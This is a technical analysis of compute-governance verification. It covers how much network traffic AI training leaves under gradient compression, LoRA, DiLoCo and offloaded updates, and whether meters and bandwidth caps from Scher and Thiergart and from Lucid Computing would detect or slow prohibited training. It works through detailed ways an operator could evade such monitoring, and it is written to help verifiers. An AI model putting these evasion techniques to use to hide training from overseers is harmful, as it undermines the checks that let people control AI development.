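In a larger test, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 14.65 using GaLore with a rank of a quarter of the model's width, and 14.61 using an 8-bit version of Adam. This was a single trial on 19.7 billion tokens, which is less than 3 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20. *GaLore 2* (2025) lists as open questions whether the original method scales to real pretraining, how to switch subspaces, and how to combine the method with current ways of splitting training across chips. A verifier can reasonably expect low-rank projection to cut pretraining traffic to a quarter, but the evidence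 doesn't support assuming a hundredfold reduction.

Continued pretraining, in which a developer trains an existing model on billions of tokens of new text, is an intermediate case. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Frankle, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) compared LoRA with full training on about 20 billion tokens of such text and on about 100,000 prompt-response pairs. Thinking Machines Lab cites the paper as evidence that LoRA does worse on very large datasets that resemble pretraining data.

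### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Low ranks work much better for fine-tuning a model that has already been trained. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model, on language-understanding tasks. At rank 4, GaLore scored 85.89 on average and LoRA 85.61, compared with 86.28 for full fine-tuning. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, GaLore at rank 4 would send only 0.05% of the gradient's entries.

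The most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning is Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, which varied the rank from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each setting. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets for instruction following and reasoning. On larger datasets, it learned normally at first, then fell behind as the adapters ran out of capacity. A Hugging Face guide with the same title explains how to reproduce the experiments with a public software library, so any developer can use the method.

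Chen and colleagues got a less favourable result for LoRA. In their tests with a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, LoRA scored 39.3%, while ZeRO-Offload, which trains all the weights, scored 45.5%. The limited memory of their laptop GPU kept LoRA to rank 8. They also used the same learning rate for every method in the coding tests, whereas Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

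A rough capacity estimate helps explain why pretraining is different. Thinking Machines Lab cites research suggesting that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that a typical training text contains at most about 1 bit of information per token. The rank-16 adapter in the example could store around 550 million bits, more than enough for a fine-tuning set of 100 million tokens. Pretraining on 1.4 trillion tokens could supply up to 1.4 trillion bits. The full model couldn't store all of that either, but it has 256 times the adapter's capacity.

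Reinforcement learning needs the least capacity. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA matched full training on mathematics problems even at rank 1. In the method tested, each answer receives a single score, which provides about one bit of information. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, which provided about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters. However, the experiments covered only mathematical reasoning, and other forms of reinforcement learning might extract more information from each answer.

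### How much traffic each kind of training leaves

The table applies these methods to the 70-billion-parameter example, again treating all its parameters as 8,192 by 8,192 matrices and using 16-bit numbers. It assumes the optimizer update runs on an outside processor, though LoRA doesn't require this.

| Method | Out per step | Back per step | Total | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offloaded update | 140 GB | 140 GB | 280 GB | Standard practice |
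| PowerSGD at rank 16, Adam outside | 0.5 GB | 140 GB | 141 GB | Small networks, without Adam |
| GaLore at rank 2,048 | 35 GB | 35 GB | 70 GB | Pretraining up to 7 billion parameters |
| LSP-Offload with $d$ = 4,096 | 35 GB | 35 GB | 70 GB | Fine-tuning up to 6.7 billion parameters |
| LoRA at rank 256 | 8.75 GB | 8.75 GB | 17.5 GB | Fine-tuning |
| LoRA at rank 16 | 0.5 GB | 0.5 GB | 1.1 GB | Fine-tuning on smaller datasets |
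| LoRA at rank 1 | 0.03 GB | 0.03 GB | 0.07 GB | Reinforcement learning on mathematics |

An operator could also quantize the projected numbers. Chen and colleagues consider quantization compatible with their method, but they used 16-bit numbers throughout, so their results don't show how much the combination would reduce quality.

The small batches common in fine-tuning partly offset LoRA's savings. If $f$ is the adapter's size as a share of the model's, an offloaded adapter update moves $4fN$ bytes per step, and the two passes take about $4NB$ FLOP. The ratio is therefore

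$$\frac{4fN}{4NB} = \frac{f}{B} \text{ bytes per FLOP.}$$

At rank 16 and a batch of 100,000 tokens, each accelerator in the example would exchange about 16 MB/s, close to the rate for pretraining with 4-bit gradients and weight changes. The operator may not be able to lower this rate much by enlarging the batch. In one experiment on 10,000 examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that large batches harmed LoRA more than they harmed full fine-tuning, and that raising the rank didn't help.

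The two runs differ more in total traffic. With 100 million tokens, the fine-tuning run would take 1,000 steps and send 1.1 TB. The 35-day pretraining run would send 105 PB with an ordinary offloaded update, or about 26 PB if the traffic were cut to a quarter. A verifier would have weeks to notice the pretraining run, but eight accelerators could finish the fine-tuning run in less than two and a half hours, and its update probably wouldn't leave the accelerators anyway.

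Reinforcement learning runs can be much longer and send even less traffic. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, was trained with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 10,400 rank-1 updates would send about 0.7 TB in total, less than three ordinary offloaded updates would. Weight updates sent to the accelerators that generate answers would also be harder to notice, because each would carry a 34 MB adapter instead of 140 GB of weights. An inference server may receive such adapters in ordinary use, since one server can hold many of them for different customers.

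Other measurements may not fully make up for the missing traffic. LoRA skips the gradients of the frozen weights, so it takes only about twice as much computation per token as inference, while full training takes about three times as much. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier also did worst on disguised LoRA training, detecting only 42.6% of it on average when trained without examples of it.

Zeroth-order training is the limiting case, in which GPUs can exchange one number per step instead of a full gradient. In Wang and colleagues' method, the GPUs share a random seed, so each can generate the same random direction and they need to exchange only the measured slope along it. Because this slope covers only one direction among billions, training generally needs far more steps than with full gradients.

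## Exchanging less often, and limits on bytes

Compression and low-rank methods shrink the data that processors exchange at every training step. Exchanging data less often would also reduce traffic. Developers already do this when slow links separate their accelerators, and some runs have exchanged data only once every 500 steps. At that rate, the 280 GB per step in the 70-billion-parameter example would fall to an average of about half a gigabyte per step. An operator who offloads the update can't easily use this method, though, because it requires each group of accelerators to have its own optimizer.

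### Inner and outer steps

Most low-communication training derives from DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, designed it for groups of accelerators with fast links inside each group and slow links between groups. It works as follows:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy on its own share of the text for $H$ steps, using AdamW, a common variant of Adam. During these inner steps, the groups send each other nothing.
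3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients, and an outer optimizer uses the average to update the shared weights.
5. Every group loads the new shared weights and begins the next round.

With $k$ groups, shared weights $\theta^{(t)}$ after round $t$, and weights $\theta_i^{(t)}$ in group $i$ at the end of its inner steps, the outer step is

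$$\Delta^{(t)} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\theta^{(t-1)} - \theta_i^{(t)}\right), \qquad \theta^{(t)} = \operatorname{OuterOpt}\left(\theta^{(t-1)}, \Delta^{(t)}\right).$$

Nesterov momentum, which adds a running average of past changes to each new one, worked best as the outer optimizer. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) points out that each group also keeps its own inner optimizer state between rounds. This state therefore never has to cross the slow links.

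Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a 150-million-parameter model with eight groups and an exchange every 500 steps, and it reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training on the same amount of text, with an exchange at every step, reached 15.30. This comparison slightly favors DiLoCo, because ordinary training needed a batch eight times as large to use the text in the same number of steps. With the original batch and eight times as many steps, ordinary training reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

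Waiting longer between exchanges makes the model somewhat worse. When Douillard and colleagues went from an exchange every 50 steps to one every 1,000, perplexity rose by 2.9%. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports that going from 128 to 512 steps cut DiLoCo's traffic to a quarter. Perplexity rose by 2.9% with two groups (from 35.35 to 36.37) and by 8.0% with four (from 33.33 to 35.99).

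### Average traffic and peak traffic

If a group sends $E$ bytes in each exchange and a training step takes $T$ seconds, its average outgoing traffic is

$$\frac{E}{HT} \text{ bytes per second.}$$

With 16-bit numbers, $E$ is $2N$ for a model with $N$ parameters, and the same amount comes back.

Suppose the 512 accelerators in the example formed eight groups of 64 and exchanged updates through a central server every 500 steps, or 68 minutes. Each group would send 140 GB and receive 140 GB per exchange, an average of 34 MB/s each way. That is about 1.1 MB/s per accelerator in both directions together, compared with 67 MB/s for the offloaded update. Exchanging 500 times less often reduces traffic only about 60-fold because each of the eight groups has to send an update for the whole model, while the accelerators in the offloaded run average their gradients first and send out only one copy.

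The exchanges are rare but large. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* that DiLoCo divides total traffic by $H$ but doesn't reduce the peak. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which proposes a looser form of synchronisation, also describes the outer step as infrequent but bandwidth-heavy. A meter that keeps a running total would show a jump of 280 GB per group every 68 minutes.

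A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, lowers peak traffic by dividing the model into fragments and exchanging them at different steps. The groups keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the result a few steps late, which hardly affects quality if the delay is short. Douillard, Rush and colleagues used 24 fragments, exchanged each one every 24 steps and allowed a delay of two steps. For the 70-billion-parameter model, each group would move about 5.8 GB each way at every step, whereas plain DiLoCo would move 140 GB each way every 24 steps.

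The average is the same in both cases. A delay only moves the bytes to a later time, as it did when Ren and colleagues let an offloaded update arrive a step late. Streaming would make a peak-based alarm less useful, but a running total would still show the traffic, and a meter would again record an exchange at every step.

### Why an offloaded update can't wait

A DiLoCo group can train alone for an hour because it holds everything that a training step needs, including the optimizer state. If an operator offloads the update to an outside processor, the accelerators don't hold the optimizer state, so they can't change their weights until that processor sends new ones.

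If they went 500 steps without an exchange, they would compute gradients for 500 batches with the same weights, which would amount to a single step with a batch of 2 billion tokens. Training with batches that large would require about 34 times the minimum amount of text, and therefore of computation, according to the equation that Bergsma and colleagues use.

The operator could avoid this by putting an optimizer on the accelerators, but then the update would no longer be offloaded. Exchanging less often would reduce traffic only by moving that work back onto the monitored chips. The accelerators would run complete training steps and hold 16 bytes of model state per parameter instead of 2, so methods that recognise ordinary training from power or GPU readings would fully apply to them.

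An outside processor could still run the outer step. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, machines with only CPUs hold the shared weights, combine the groups' updates and send back the result. This is a small, simple calculation, so moving it outside doesn't make the accelerators' work look any less like training.

Compression is therefore a bigger threat than less frequent exchanges to the fifth premise, that the operator can't shrink the traffic enough to hide it without unacceptable drawbacks. An operator can compress an offloaded update to a quarter of its size with little loss of quality, but can make fewer exchanges only by using larger batches, which soon become wasteful, or by giving up the split.

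Low-communication training matters more for a verifier who watches the network for signs of training in general. In an ordinary run, the traffic between accelerators in different servers can be hundreds of times the traffic of an offloaded update. DiLoCo removes much of that signal. An operator could also spread one run over several sites that each look too small to matter.

### The largest low-communication runs

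Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, over the internet by combining infrequent exchanges with sparse 2-bit updates. Each participant had at least eight B200 GPUs and trained for 30 inner steps, which took 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange. Its GPUs were therefore computing about 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter run, an exchange after every 100 steps took 8.3 minutes, and GPUs were computing about 82% of the time.

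The 70-second figure is hard to reconcile with the message size. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each participant's update is about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the 110 Mb/s limit that Lidin and colleagues assume. A verifier would do better to base its expectations on message sizes than on reported times.

The incoming traffic was also much larger than the outgoing traffic because each participant downloaded the updates of all the others. With 20 participants, this comes to about 37 GB per round. A meter that counted only outgoing bytes would miss most of the traffic.

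Covenant-72B performs several years behind the best models. Clark notes in *ImportAI 449* that it matches Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. INTELLECT-1 did worse for its size, scoring 32.7% on MMLU, while the smaller Llama 2 7B scored 41.7%.

Google DeepMind has reported better-controlled results with smaller models. Its system, Decoupled DiLoCo, lets each group continue when another fails or falls behind. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training, and the two methods also performed about equally at 9 billion parameters. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the company's announcement, reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 Gb/s. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gb/s, while ordinary data-parallel training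 needed 198 Gb/s.

0G claims a larger figure for its system DiLoCoX, which it says it scaled to 107 billion parameters with communication 357 times as efficient as a standard all-reduce. 0G makes this claim in a comparison with Covenant-72B and describes DiLoCoX as a training framework, so the claim is weaker evidence than a finished model that outsiders can test.

### A test on two servers

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, July 2026) tested whether a simple network meter could detect both ordinary training and DiLoCo. The experiment used two servers with two A100 GPUs each, joined by one 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A monitoring program on each server read the network and PCIe counters and exported them every 15 seconds to a database, which raised an alert if traffic exceeded a threshold.

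The servers ran several kinds of work:

- **Training.** Sarbakysh and Moskvin fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1 and a small mixture-of-experts model, with the weights sharded across all four GPUs. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s.
- **Text.** A 70-billion-parameter model answering questions on one server produced about 10 KB/s of traffic.
- **Images and video.** Image generation reached 700 KB/s in bursts. Video generation produced less, because each clip took so long to compute.

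They proposed alerts at 1 MB/s and at 2 GB per hour. A hard limit of 1 MB/s would also have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. Total traffic between the servers fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB. The link was idle for long periods, but each exchange produced a burst of 0.15 to 0.20 GB/s, easily enough to trigger an alert.

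That result is encouraging for a verifier, although they tested only a basic form of DiLoCo. With the more efficient form in Lidin and colleagues' run, each participant would send about 5.6 GB an hour and receive more than 100 GB. The outgoing traffic would exceed the experiment's hourly limit, but by less than a factor of three, even though the model is nine times as large.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the hourly total more reliable than an alert based on the latest reading, because readings 15 seconds apart can miss short transfers.

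The traffic gap between training and inference is probably smaller in a real data center than in this experiment. The text model ran on a single server, so only questions and answers crossed the network. Services that send caches between servers produce far more traffic. Eight GPUs in the *Prefill-as-a-Service* test sent out about 7.5 GB/s, more than the training runs produced here. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that they didn't account for such optimizations and that production inference might look different.

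Sarbakysh and Moskvin list other limitations. Their software runs on the operator's own machines, and they say its reports would be trivial to forge. It monitors only the main network card and the PCIe links, so it would miss traffic through another network port. They tested only small models on four GPUs. They left LoRA and reinforcement learning for future work, although both produce much less traffic than full training. Scher, who supervised the project, co-wrote an earlier proposal for such limits, so this isn't an independent test of the idea.

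### From measuring traffic to capping it

A verifier who receives an alert still has to investigate it, whereas a cap on bandwidth slows prohibited training even if no one recognises it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace this idea to Kulp and colleagues, who proposed in 2024 that manufacturers build chips into a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but could not easily be connected to other chips at high speed.

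Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to chips already in use. In their design, pods of 128 chips would connect to everything else through a switch with a slow setting of perhaps 1 Mb/s and a fast one of perhaps 400 Gb/s. Inspectors and cameras would check which setting was in use, and a metal enclosure around each pod could block hidden radio links.

They derived the 1 Mb/s cap from Llama 3.1 405B. Its 16-bit gradient is about 810 GB and each training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod in a data-parallel run would have to send and receive 131 GB/s. A pod that only read prompts would need at most 85 KB/s, about 1.5 million times less. To allow for better training methods, they assumed an operator could compress gradients 100-fold and exchange them 100 times less often, which lowers the requirement to 13.1 MB/s. A cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 KB/s, would still slow that run about 100-fold.

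Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two savings gives only a rough estimate, because the compression result came from fine-tuning. Later evidence suggests that their allowance was reasonable. Lidin and colleagues compressed updates by a factor of 73 relative to 16-bit numbers and exchanged them every 30 steps, for a combined reduction of about 2,200-fold, compared with the 10,000-fold that Scher and Thiergart assumed.

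They also considered an operator who divides a model's layers among pods, so that the pods exchange activations instead of gradients. For a very deep model with a width of 5,000, the cap would let through 12.5 tokens a second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

Such a tight cap hinders permitted work. Loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 Mb/s would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing the fast setting occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. The verifier would need to know what crossed the link then. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. Image services would be harder to accommodate, because a single server in the experiment produced bursts more than five times as large as the cap for a whole pod.

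Sarbakysh and Moskvin also report that an organisation called Amodo has built a prototype that uses DPU network cards to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays. That would take the limit out of the server's main software, but the verifier would still have to trust the DPU.

### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, the most detailed recent proposal, combines a looser cap with other restrictions. Each pod is a rack of 72 GPUs, and a device at its boundary limits traffic to 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. This comes to about 14 Mb/s, or 1.7 MB/s, per GPU. A router that the verifier helped design sends each inference request to a random pod, and pods can't contact one another directly.

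Lucid chose the cap by estimating how much traffic a pod could need for inference. At full speed, a pod serving text would receive 5 to 6 MB/s and send 1 to 2 MB/s. Requests with many images could raise incoming traffic to between 30 and 60 MB/s. The cap of 125 MB/s would be at least twice that.

The design is intended to stop an operator from training a model much larger than the ones the pods are meant to serve. Lucid assumes that today's largest models have about 6 trillion parameters and considers an attempt to train one with 60 trillion. At 8 bytes per parameter, an optimistic figure, the training state would take up 480 TB. A pod has 13.5 TB of GPU memory, or 30.5 TB including CPU memory. DiLoCo needs a full copy of the model in each group, so each group would have to span at least 16 pods, and every inner step would send traffic across the capped links.

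The least bad option for the operator would be to give each pod some of the layers. Lucid estimates the slowdown as

$$I \geq \frac{\tau_0 \times 2(S-1) \times b}{f\beta},$$

where $\tau_0$ is the number of tokens a second that a pod could train on without the cap, $S$ is the number of pods that the model spans, $b$ is the number of bytes sent per token at each boundary, and $\beta$ is the cap. The remaining term, $f$, is the share of pods that hold the layers a given message is meant for. Because the router picks pods at random, only that share of messages reaches a useful destination.

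Lucid's most cautious case sets $\tau_0$ to 12,000 and $S$ to 16, so each token crosses 15 boundaries in the forward pass and 15 in the backward pass. Activations take up about 32 KB per token, or 8 KB after fourfold compression. One pod in 16 holds the right layers. With a cap of 125 MB/s, training slows by a factor of about 370, which Lucid reports as at least 350. Its central estimates run from 1,000 to 10,000.

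These numbers are Lucid's estimates for its own design, which the company says it hasn't built or had anyone try to defeat. It also says that an AI research tool generated the appendix with the calculations. The arithmetic follows from the formula, but the assumptions could still be wrong. At least one statement in the appendix is out of date. It gives the size of the largest public DiLoCo-style runs as about 10 billion parameters, but Lidin and colleagues' model is seven times that size. The mistake doesn't change the estimate for a 60-trillion-parameter model, which wouldn't fit in one pod.

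The estimated slowdown also depends heavily on which pods are behind each router. According to the appendix, it could fall to about 25 if the operator could choose them. The appendix therefore recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. The slowdown is also inversely proportional to the cap, so a cap of 10 Gb/s would reduce the slowdown from 350 to 35.

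These restrictions would burden honest operators. With random routing, the next message in a conversation usually goes to a different pod, which has to process the whole conversation again instead of reusing the conversation's cache. Services could no longer run prefill and decode in separate pods, because just eight GPUs would send 7.5 GB/s of cache, 60 times the cap for all 72 GPUs. Web searches and other tools would also have to run outside the pods.

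### What the caps mean for offloading

The most practical form of offloading runs the optimizer update on the CPU in the same server. The traffic this creates never reaches the capped network link, so none of the caps described here limit it.

Lucid's appendix even assumes such offloading. In the operator's favor, it assumes that traffic between GPUs and CPUs inside a pod adds no delay, because the links between them run at 900 GB/s. Using CPU memory lets the 60-trillion-parameter model span 16 pods instead of 36. The estimated slowdown, with compressed activations, falls from about 2,000-fold to 370-fold.

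A smaller model can be trained in a single pod. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example has 1.1 TB of model state, which easily fits in one of Lucid's pods. Training it on 72 accelerators would take about eight months instead of five weeks, but no gradients would leave the pod. Lucid acknowledges that its estimate doesn't cover models that fit in one pod. For those, a verifier would have to rely on the design's rule that pods handle only inference requests. If eight groups of 64 accelerators trained the model with DiLoCo, each group would need an average of 34 MB/s in each direction, about a quarter of Lucid's limit. Scher and Thiergart's tighter cap would be a real obstacle to this, because each 140 GB exchange would take 13 days.

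The caps do apply to an offloaded update if the outside processor is outside the pod. They limit each direction separately, and the example's 67 MB/s per accelerator counts both directions, so the rate to compare with them is 33 MB/s. The table compares the 33 MB/s and the compressed rates with each accelerator's share of the two caps, which is 1.7 MB/s under Lucid's design and about 1 KB/s under Scher and Thiergart's.

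| What crosses in each step | Rate each way, per accelerator | Multiple of Lucid's cap | Multiple of Scher and Thiergart's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit gradients and weights | 33 MB/s | 19 | 34,000 |
| The same, with batches of 12 million tokens | 11 MB/s | 6.4 | 11,000 |
| 4-bit gradients and weight changes | 8.3 MB/s | 4.8 | 8,500 |
| 1-bit gradients and weight changes | 2.1 MB/s | 1.2 | 2,100 |

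If computation and transfer overlapped perfectly, the caps would slow training by these same multiples. Under Lucid's cap, the five-week run would take almost two years uncompressed, less than six months with 4-bit numbers, and about six weeks with 1-bit numbers, although no one has shown that 1-bit numbers work at every step for a model of this size.

Lucid's cap would therefore deter a simple offloaded update but give little protection against a heavily compressed one. Lucid's claimed slowdown by a factor of at least 350 doesn't apply here, because it is for a far larger model and a different way of dividing the work. Scher and Thiergart's cap leaves a much wider margin, but many real services couldn't operate under it.

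Neither cap limits LoRA fine-tuning, because its update can stay on the accelerators. Reinforcement learning consists largely of generating answers, which a cap designed to allow inference has to permit.

A verifier could strengthen a cap like Lucid's by setting a separate limit for each direction, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, because inference needs much less outgoing bandwidth than incoming. Lucid estimates that a pod would send at most about 10 MB/s, and only if it returned large numbers of embeddings (vectors that represent pieces of text). An outgoing limit of 20 MB/s would be twice that maximum, but sending the 16-bit gradients from the example would take 120 times the limit, and sending 1-bit gradients would take more than seven times the limit.

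The device that enforces the cap could also record how much of it each pod uses. A pod that sent 125 MB/s all day would stand out among pods serving text, which send 1 to 2 MB/s.
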